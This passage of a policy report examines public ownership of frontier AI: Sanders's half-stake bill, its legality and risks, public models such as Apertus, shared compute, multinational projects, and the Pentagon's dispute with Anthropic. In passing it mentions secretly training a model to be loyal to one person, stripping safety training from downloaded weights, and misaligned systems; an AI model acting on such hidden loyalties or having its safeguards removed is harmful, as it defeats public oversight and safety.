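This is true only in that the government would pay nothing for the shares and so could not lose a purchase price. The fund would own half the stock and bear half of any fall in the stock's value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. A fall of that size would shrink the fund from $7 trillion to $1.5 trillion and the 5 percent payout from $1,020 to about $225. By then, families and schools might be relying on the money, and Congress would have to cut their payments, raise taxes or borrow.

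The danger is plausible. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (28 August 2026) notes that American share prices were historically high and that investment booms in new technology have often ended in sharp falls.

Critics also expect a government that owned half the industry to rescue it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure the companies never failed. The bill would ban the commission from using the fund's money to save a failing firm, but Congress could still pay for a bail-out out of general taxes. If most households received a cheque each year that depended on the companies' value, voters might well demand a bail-out. Governments can also come under pressure to rescue companies they do not own, as the American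 government did with banks in 2008, so public ownership would increase a risk that already exists.

### Whether Congress can take the shares

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argued, before Sanders had published the bill's text, that the plan would break this rule. Compensation at market value would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The government could therefore afford the plan only if the courts accepted the transfer as a tax, which requires no compensation.

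The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz developed the idea of an AI tax that companies would pay in stock. In an essay for the LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, they argue that governments may collect taxes in goods as well as money. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to hand over a tenth of their empty shells or the equivalent in money.

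A later case, decided in 2015, points the other way. The Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without compensation, under a scheme that had taken 47 percent of it in one year. It distinguished the raisins, which had belonged to the growers all along, from wild oysters, which under Maryland law belonged to the state until somebody harvested them.

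The bill's opening findings make a version of the oyster argument, calling AI a "public resource" whose value comes from humanity's collective intelligence. But a court would probably ask who owned the company's stock, not who wrote the text that trained its models. Issuing new shares may help Sanders more, because the government would not take any share that somebody already held. Opponents can answer that diluting every shareholder by half has the same effect on their wealth as taking half their shares.

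The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states according to population, which would be unworkable here. Income taxes are exempt, and so are excises, which are taxes on an activity. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, but the amount a company owed would depend on its outstanding stock, not on how much AI business it did that year, so a court might treat it as a tax on property.

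The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law, but takes no side. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax quite like this one. The raisin decision suggests that a challenge would have a serious chance of success, perhaps a better one than the bill's defenders acknowledge.

### Smaller stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. A more definite plan emerged in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested every leading American developer put 5 percent of its shares into a common fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's own contribution would be worth more than $40 billion. The talks had reportedly gone on for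 more than a year but were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress. Sanders told the Associated Press that people who make such offers may hope to "buy off the public".

Trump told reporters in June that a stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. Mueller found that senior officials disagreed about where the shares should go. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured Trump Accounts, which are new federal investment accounts for children. The choice would affect control as well as income, because a fund could cast all its votes together, but nobody could do so for shares in millions of separate accounts unless the law appointed someone. The Treasury already accepts large gifts of publicly traded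 stock for the accounts, so a listed AI company might be able to contribute without new legislation.

The US government's holding in the chip maker Intel is the nearest precedent. In August 2025, the government invested $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants Intel was due to receive, and got 9.9 percent of the company. The shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That is a paper gain of roughly $35 billion, or about $100 per resident, but no resident has received a payment. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that income from the government's holdings goes back to the government with no specific use set in advance.

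Repeating the Intel deal with an AI developer would be expensive, since 9.9 percent of Anthropic was worth about $96 billion in the summer of 2026. The Intel stake also gives the government little formal control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel, by contrast, it holds a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain major decisions but no claim on profits.

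| Arrangement | Income for the public | Control for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of dividends and of any rise in value | Half the votes and possibly most directors |
| OpenAI's reported proposal | 5 percent of dividends and of any rise in value | Little, even if the shares carry votes |
| Trump's suggestion | Unknown, but from a small stake | Unknown |
| Intel holding | 9.9 percent of dividends and of any rise in value | No board seat; usually votes with the board |
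| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over some decisions |

For premise 4, which requires democratic control, the golden share is more useful than OpenAI's proposal. A government that could veto the release of a dangerous model would have more control over safety than one that held 5 percent of the developer's stock, and it would have no financial reason to approve the release. But a golden share would let the government block a developer's actions, not initiate them, so it would work much like a licence.

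Even a small holding gives the government an interest in the companies' success. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and that owning it would encourage the government to help the company grow. When news of OpenAI's 5 percent proposal broke, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If the government held a stake in OpenAI, it would profit from approving the release.

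The federal government already has some of this conflict because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Owning 5 percent of the stock would add modestly to that interest, and owning 50 percent would add a great deal. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that lowered the companies' value by a tenth would cost each resident about $100 a year if the fund paid out in full. To try to manage the conflict, the bill directs the commission to pursue safety and other public goals instead of returns, but that instruction would not apply to voters who had come to expect the money.

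### Norway and Alaska

Sanders says his fund would extend what Norway and Alaska already do. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, responds that Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue, whereas Sanders would take shares from private companies. A supporter who regards training data as common property might see less difference between these sources, but the funds also differ in what they own.

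Norway sells a risky local resource and invests the proceeds widely. Prospect reports that Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world and is worth more than $390,000 per citizen. It cannot hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one listed company, so it can press managers to change course but seldom compel them. Sanders's fund would hold half the votes in a limited number of companies, nearly all of which would suffer if the AI boom ended. Spreading the risk would mean selling the shares that give the public control. The fund would also be much smaller relative to population, at about $20,000 per resident.

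Alaska's fund is a closer comparison because it pays residents directly. It held $91 billion in July 2026, which happens to equal the combined value of 5 percent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. That amount is roughly $123,000 for each of about 740,000 Alaskans, but only $265 per person if divided among all Americans.

Politics also affects the size of Alaska's dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The state set it at $1,200 for 2026. Five percent of the fund would come to about $6,000 per resident, but most of the money goes to the state budget. Congress would have the same choice between dividends and government spending under Sanders's bill. Alaska bases its yearly withdrawal on the fund's average value over five years, so a crash reduces the withdrawal gradually. The bill uses a one-year average, so most of the reduction would come almost at once.

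### Public support and progress since the summer

According to Schena, about seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey were in favour of making AI companies hand over half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, described as a way for the government to save and invest its surplus revenue for long-term stability. The result is striking because respondents supported a specific share rather than public shareholding in general.

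The wording probably increased support, though. It described a cautious savings fund built from a surplus and did not mention government directors, lower investment or possible losses. Schena does not name the pollster or say whether this was the exact wording. A question that also included the critics' arguments might get a very different answer, so the result is better evidence that people want a share of AI's gains than that they want the government to run AI companies.

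Public support has not yet moved Congress. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Mueller found Republican senators sceptical of even Trump's milder idea. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were cool towards it too. Some people who share Sanders's aims would also prefer another route. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, do not oppose taking stock outright but think there are better ways to achieve the senator's goals. (The first of these writers is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

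The Congressional Research Service reported in August that no details of Trump's plan were public as of July. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September covers internal controls and audits, not shares. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described both Trump's and Sanders's ideas as proposals. Unless both houses pass Sanders's bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders or another member would have to reintroduce it.

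## Public laboratories, shared compute and commons

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public a half stake in each AI company, but the companies would still train and sell the models. Under other schemes, a government, a group of countries or a community of users directly holds models or chips. Some of these schemes already operate, though none has produced a frontier model.

| Scheme | Who owns what | Who decides | Who pays | Who gets access | What exists |
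|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised developer | A government owns the company and its weights | Managers, under a legislature's oversight | Taxpayers and customers | Whoever the government chooses to serve | No frontier developer |
| Public option | A public institution owns a model that competes with private ones | The institution | Taxpayers | Usually everyone | National models in Switzerland, Singapore and Spain |
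| Public compute | Public agencies own or pay for chips | Officials and expert panels | Taxpayers, sometimes with company donations | Approved researchers and firms | American and European programmes |
| Multinational project | Member countries share a laboratory or company | A board that answers to the members | Members, and later customers | Members first | Proposals |
| Cooperative or commons | Members hold data, models or tools together | Members | Members and grant-makers | Members, or everyone | Many examples, none at the frontier |

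### Nationalising a developer

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their summer 2026 valuations would cost about $1.8 trillion. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; again Nathan Sanders, not the senator) suggest that the government wait for a lower price and take over the two companies only if investors decide that neither will ever earn a good return. They think this could happen because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

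Their plan would split each company in two. The research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing them. The computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners, and regulators would balance its charges against its need to invest. Staff would move to civil-service pay. The new agencies would take no advertising and train only on appropriately licensed data, and they would decide how much to spend on training by weighing the cost against the public benefit.

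A collapse would lower the purchase price but not the running costs. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is a quarter of that. Customers would pay some of the running costs, but probably not all, since the company would have failed despite their payments. Schneier and Sanders expect savings once the laboratories stop repeating each other's training runs. But Google and the Chinese developers would still be competing, so the public laboratories could save a great deal only by accepting a slower pace.

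The computing half of the plan is difficult too, because both companies rent nearly all their chips. To create a compute utility, the government would also have to buy hardware from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could survive losing a large customer.

### A public option

A public option leaves private models on the market, so nobody loses property, and people who distrust the state can use a private model instead. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) advises governments on whether to buy AI or build it, drawing on experience with Singapore's and Switzerland's public models.

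Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control, but adapting an open-weight model takes far less computing. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, made one of its SEA-LION models by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama in Southeast Asian languages. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, compared with about 6 million for a Swiss model of the same size trained from scratch. Singapore controls the adapted weights, but it depended on Meta to publish the original and has no guarantee that Meta will publish a better one.

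Getting people to use a public model may be harder than building it. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes many publicly funded models as unused, and reports that the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent worldwide. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to concentrate on work that companies neglect or that requires unusual trust, such as serving speakers of less common languages. This seems sensible, but a public model that avoids competing with OpenAI will put little pressure on OpenAI to change. A government also has to keep paying for improvements, because commercial developers usually replace their models within a year and users come to expect better ones.

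### Apertus, a working public model

Switzerland has one of the most developed public options. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the first version on text in more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, which also accepts images and sound, followed in 2026.

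The larger first version used 4,096 Nvidia chips for about 6 million chip-hours. Lu and colleagues give no price for this, but their figures for a comparable American model imply about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the final training run would have cost about $12 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the electricity alone at more than a million Swiss francs. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre has committed over 10 million chip-hours to this and related models, and the board that supervises the two universities also provides funding.

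The centre's supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, according to *Apertus* (2025), the project's first technical report. Each chip is roughly equivalent to an H100. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 160 times as much compute as Alps provides, enough to supply those 6 million chip-hours in three and a half hours. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained their model at night and at weekends because another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks.

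Apertus is much more open than a typical open-weight model. Its developers publish the training data, the code and the training methods as well as the weights. They removed personal information and the pages of website owners who had opted out, including those who did so after their pages were first collected. They also publish a charter of the principles they want the model to follow, so someone who disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain the model. But this openness does not give users a vote on what to train next. The universities and the supercomputing centre decide that, and Swiss voters influence them only indirectly.

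The model's weakness is its performance. The table gives percentage scores from Xu and colleagues. They compared Apertus on these tests only with other models that anyone can download, and none of the models used extended reasoning.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) | Google's Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
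| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the science test, so the first Apertus did little better than chance. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored above 85 percent on a selection of the same questions, though with extended reasoning. Version 1.5 improved on every test in the table but did worse than Llama 3.3 on 17 of the 19 tests that Xu and colleagues report, including the one about Switzerland. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, when it was already behind the frontier. These scores suggest that Apertus is more than two years behind the major corporate models,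 a wider gap than the one or two years estimated in Schneier and Sanders's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026).

Apertus does better at work that companies have neglected. Bilingual raters gave the small version of Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Two other European models got 3.5 and 0. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus because it wanted to keep its many confidential documents in-house, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) also offers anyone a way to chat with the model.

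### Public compute and its budgets

A government can provide computing power without building a model. The US National AI Research Resource gives approved researchers access to computing and data from many sources. The National Science Foundation began piloting it in January 2024, with contributions from federal agencies and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the European Union and its member countries to buy supercomputers, which national centres run. Since 2024 it has set up "AI factories", which offer European researchers and companies computing time for training AI.

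Garrido-Merchán calls the American programme a "state-anchored quasi-commons". The public provides the resource, but officials decide who may use it and for how long. In a full commons, the users would help set those rules. Still, both programmes let people outside the large companies do research they could not otherwise afford, including research on safety.

The programmes are small by the standards of frontier developers. Jupiter, a European supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips. Abecassis and colleagues describe plans for five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if each of those half a million chips had the capacity of 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have less compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

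Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy provides C$2 billion over five years, or an average of C$400 million a year. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 is at least 125 times that annual amount, even without adjusting for the US dollar's higher value.

The comparison exaggerates Canada's disadvantage in one respect, because OpenAI's money also pays for serving hundreds of millions of users. A national laboratory could spend less by serving far fewer people and copying methods that others had paid to discover. This budget would easily cover a model like Apertus, but not training frontier models year after year, which Schneier and Sanders do not want Canada to attempt. They worry more that the money will pass through Canada to American technology companies, and would rather see it spent on a fully open public model.

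### Projects owned by several countries

Countries that cannot afford a frontier developer alone might share one. CERN's member states fund the physics laboratory roughly in proportion to their national income and share its results, and a "CERN for AI" would do the same for AI research. Tan and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because research consortia tend to pursue many separate agendas and lack the capital and incentive to make something people want to use.

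They prefer a company modelled on Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers. Each country would contribute an existing organisation, such as Mistral or Spain's national supercomputing centre. The joint company would train the basic models and sell access through a single service. National members would adapt the models to their own languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly planes from a common manufacturer. Governments could buy shares, promise to become customers or provide public data and chips.

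Tan and colleagues want the company to start with about four laboratories and use existing open models at first. They estimate that ten people could produce a first version in three months with about $150,000 of computing. To limit political interference, they would avoid permanent national quotas for who does which work and plan how to close the company if it failed to deliver.

The more ambitious Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes that middle powers train frontier models together at a few main sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for guaranteed access. Their governments would oversee the project, but its managers would have enough independence to act quickly.

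The blueprint extrapolates from past cost growth to project what the leading developers will spend on hardware. It projects that the cost of the largest training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. The European Union's existing commitments of more than €20 billion would buy about one such cluster, but a leading developer uses several at once. Matching OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $70 billion, about a third of one percent of the yearly output of the G7 countries other than the United States. Those countries could afford it, but OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year.

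Abecassis and colleagues are also optimistic about recruiting staff. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope to attract them with good salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible development. But the count includes people who left those countries for American companies, and where they grew up is a weak reason to give up a job at a company like OpenAI.

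### Cooperatives and commons

Garrido-Merchán classifies AI commons by whether their members share data, compute, models, energy, or knowledge such as tests and software tools. He also asks how well each carries out the tasks that Ostrom found in lasting commons, such as monitoring use and settling disputes. He identifies ten recurring types.

One kind of commons is the data cooperative, whose members pool their personal data, vote on how the cooperative may use it and share what it earns. Another is a group of hospitals that train a model together without exchanging patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in its weights to a coordinator, which averages them into a new shared model. A third is the volunteer-built language model, such as BLOOM, which its contributors trained on a French public supercomputer and published under a licence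 that restricts harmful uses.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that a commons in only one resource is fragile, because others can regain control through the resources its members do not share. A data cooperative without chips has to rent them, and an open-weight model leaves its users dependent on whoever can afford to train the next one. He expects commons to last longer when they combine several resources, such as member-owned data, public compute and openly licensed models. He rates how well each type works by his own judgement and calls the ratings "a map, not a measurement", but his argument about chips is hard to dispute.

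AI commons also have few ways to deal with members who break the rules. Ostrom's fishing communities could begin with a small fine, but the hospitals can do little except expel a member that sends corrupted updates. Free-riding may be a larger obstacle at the frontier. Using a free model does not deplete it, but a company can profit from the model without helping to pay for its successor. A frontier commons would have to raise billions of dollars from people who could download the model whether or not they had contributed. Governments solve that problem with taxes, which is perhaps why the most ambitious proposals rely on them.

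### Whether a public model must reach the frontier

Schneier and Sanders think a public model could be a year or two behind the frontier and still be good enough for most purposes, including tutoring, medical paperwork and bus timetables, and that chasing superintelligence wastes public money. A public model would also let citizens debate questions that companies now decide in private, such as how the model uses copyrighted work or what it does when a user seems dangerous.

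Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries, at least those that want to be independent, should not rely on free open-weight models. They expect governments to block the release of these models once they become useful for weapons, which would leave countries that had relied on them further behind. Slightly worse AI in every business would also add up to a real economic loss. And if AI begins to do most AI research, a gap of months could turn into one that followers cannot close.

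Apertus illustrates a problem with the first answer. A government that will settle for a model somewhat behind the frontier can already download a better one than Apertus for free. Apertus adds known training data, support for neglected languages, and a team that could keep working if companies stopped publishing weights. Those benefits justify a cost of tens of millions of dollars, but they bring little power over frontier developers.

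A public model that lags behind the frontier can improve public services and protect confidential documents, but it cannot stop a private developer from releasing something dangerous or using a more capable model to gain political power, which are the outcomes in premise 2. To satisfy premise 4, the public would have to control the frontier models themselves. Of these schemes, only nationalisation or a very well-funded multinational project could achieve that.

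Openness would also become riskier if public models reached the frontier. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safety training. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability. A public frontier model would lack that defence, and its owners might have to keep its weights as secret as OpenAI keeps its own.

### Dependence on private chips, clouds and staff

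Critics of public AI object that governments would still rely on the companies they wanted to escape. Apertus runs on Nvidia chips in Alps, a machine built by the American company HPE. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls technical help from both companies "instrumental". SATW considers Switzerland lucky to have bought the chips before the United States restricted their export. Even the charter training of the smaller Apertus 1.5 used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to criticise its answers. Switzerland also has little bargaining power as a customer, since all of Alps has less than 0.1% of the AI computing capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

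Staffing a public laboratory may be harder than supplying it with chips. Lu and colleagues warn that losing a single lead designer can delay a frontier project by months or years. Schneier and Sanders would let researchers leave if they will not accept civil-service pay, and many of the best researchers at a nationalised OpenAI probably would leave.

Some past state-led projects are a partial answer, because their public sponsors bought essential parts from companies and still decided what to build. The first Airbus, the A300, flew with engines from the American company General Electric, and private contractors built most of the Apollo spacecraft for NASA. Owning chips also gives more security than renting them. If the United States stopped exporting chips, Alps would keep running until its own wore out or became obsolete, while a cloud company could end a rental much sooner.

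The record is mixed, though. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting, and the ITER fusion reactor, which has fallen years behind schedule as political and financial support has varied. They credit Airbus's success to steady government money and a product that airlines wanted. Airbus also had decades to catch up, as it was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner design can sell for decades, so a late entrant could still earn back its costs, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

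## Whether public owners would govern AI democratically and safely

Even if a government acquired a frontier developer and enough chips to keep it at the frontier, Premise 4 would still depend on whether citizens could direct the developer and would do so safely. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, hope that public shares could give people a say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. But they point out that the Trump administration has announced stakes in more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate. A state can evidently become a large shareholder without its citizens having a say in the decision.

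### From the voter to the model

Under most proposals, citizens would control a publicly owned model through several layers of other people.

| Link | How control passes down | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to legislature | Elections | People vote on many issues at once, and AI may decide few votes |
| Legislature to board | Appointments, laws and budgets | Parties appoint loyalists, or a new government changes the board's instructions |
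| Board to managers | Hiring, dismissal and votes on major decisions | Managers know more than the board and choose what to report |
| Managers to model | Training and testing | The model does something its developers did not intend |

Secrecy weakens every link except perhaps the last. During the Second World War, Congress funded the atomic bomb although most members did not know what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Public developers can be transparent. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* rates Switzerland's Apertus far above OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for transparency. But the owner of a public frontier model would need more secrecy, which would also make it easier for managers to hide mistakes.

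Expertise creates a similar problem even when nothing is secret. A board member who cannot judge whether a model is safe has to rely on the people who built it, and they may want to release it. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* argues that public ownership would certainly bring strong bureaucratic oversight, but that having a few government experts decide technical questions with little transparency falls short of the democratic ideal. That is probably too dismissive, since democracies let experts set interest rates and approve drugs, and can still change those experts' instructions. But with this kind of delegation, the public would mostly control an AI developer's general aims, and only if somebody outside the developer could tell whether it was pursuing them.

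Control of the commission in Senator Sanders's bill would depend heavily on appointments. The bill limits each party to four of the seven seats, but four is a majority, and the Senate majority leader would list the candidates for four seats. A party that held both the presidency and the Senate could therefore control the commission. If different parties held them, seats might stay empty. The Federal Election Commission, which has a similar limit on party membership, has repeatedly lost the quorum it needs to act.

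Five-year terms would protect the commissioners from a change of government only if the president could not dismiss them early. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended. If Congress created an AI commission, it would have to expect future presidents to try the same.

### Joining frontier AI to state power

Critics of public ownership fear that adding frontier AI to a government's existing powers would concentrate power more than leaving AI with several rival companies, even if each step of democratic oversight worked fairly well.

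Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this fear in the extreme case of Western countries merging their leading developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The paper identifies three ways in which a merger would concentrate power. First, it would remove rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to them. Second, a project without competitors would have less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. Third, because there is only one president, the White House could work much more closely with one project than with five.

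Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and a law could forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal a rule, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. Its best guess is that a single project would "probably" do more harm than good, though it is very unsure and says nobody should be confident of the opposite.

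Public ownership does not require merging AI developers. Sanders's bill would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as separate companies, and its ban on using the commission's votes to coordinate them would preserve some rivalry. Still, the same seven people would hold half the votes in each company. Forethought's argument hardly applies to a public option, which would add a developer without removing any. The argument is strongest against nationalising every frontier developer, which would also give the public the most control.

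The objection also assumes that private developers are independent enough to refuse a government's demands. Anthropic tested that assumption in 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

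On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

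The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she blocked both bans. She accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or see into a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and challenges under that law go to an appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's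 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

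The dispute counts against premise 3, which depends on governments being too weak to control AI companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the government imposed it without passing a law or buying a share. But the government acted as an angry customer rather than a regulator, and it used its power to remove safeguards.

Anthropic had less power to refuse than the publicity suggested. Its two restrictions existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One developer's refusal therefore could not keep AI out of these uses, though it did make the demand public. Anthropic could also sue, as a private company with a right to free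 speech. Managers at a state-owned laboratory could object or resign, but the laboratory could hardly claim free speech against the government that owned it.

The Pentagon's case is partly democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor controlling lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Anyone who wants democratic control of AI should take this objection seriously, because Amodei is unelected too. But "lawful" covers whatever Congress has not prohibited, including things it may never have considered. A statute on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would settle the matter more democratically than a company's terms of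 use, and Congress could pass one without the government owning any part of Anthropic.

If Sanders's commission had already existed, it could have voted for directors who would accept the Pentagon's terms. It could also have supported the refusal, with a better claim than Amodei to speak for the public. The first seems more likely, because the president, who would have nominated the commission's members, was calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

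### When the owner is also the regulator

The Competitive Enterprise Institute warns that a government with shares in AI companies would also be their military partner, subsidiser, regulator and customer. It thinks the greatest danger is AI aligned with political power, rather than AI misaligned with humanity. That ranking is debatable, since a misaligned system could be dangerous under any government, but the conflict of roles has a clear precedent.

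In 1947 the United States gave its nuclear materials and weapons plants to the Atomic Energy Commission. The president nominated its five civilian members and the Senate confirmed them. The commission tested bombs in Nevada while assuring people downwind that the fallout was harmless. In 1990 Congress apologised to them and set up a compensation fund. From 1954 the commission also had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics concluded that it could not do both well, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave reactor regulation to a separate agency.

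In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro reported that public facilities broke American clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized when they did. A fine is a weak threat to an agency that pays it with taxpayers' money, and a public body can appeal to politicians for leniency. Power plants and waterworks are very different from frontier AI, but both explanations could also apply to a publicly owned AI developer.

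Congress could give ownership and regulation of AI to separate agencies from the start. This would help, though the same president would nominate the heads of both, and the same Congress would want dividends from the owner and safety from the regulator. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators would be more independent.

Voters might not want caution. A public that received AI dividends would lose money from any delay, and a government could present a pause as helping China. Voters could also favour caution, as the American votes against data centres suggest. Democratic control would pass either preference on to the developer, so it makes AI safer only when voters, or the people they elect, want it to be safer. Voters also have little reason to consider harm to people abroad or to later generations.

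Rival states complicate this further. Forethought notes that teams might still compete inside a merged Western project, and that the merger's effect on the race with China is hard to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal Western model weights. A government that had taken over the industry to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop development.

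However, a public owner can halt a project simply by ordering it to stop, which is perhaps the best example of something it could do that a strong regulator could not. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States closed its programme and destroyed its stocks. No company had profits to defend, and nobody had to prove in court that the programme was illegal. A regulator that suspended a private developer's training run might face months of litigation.

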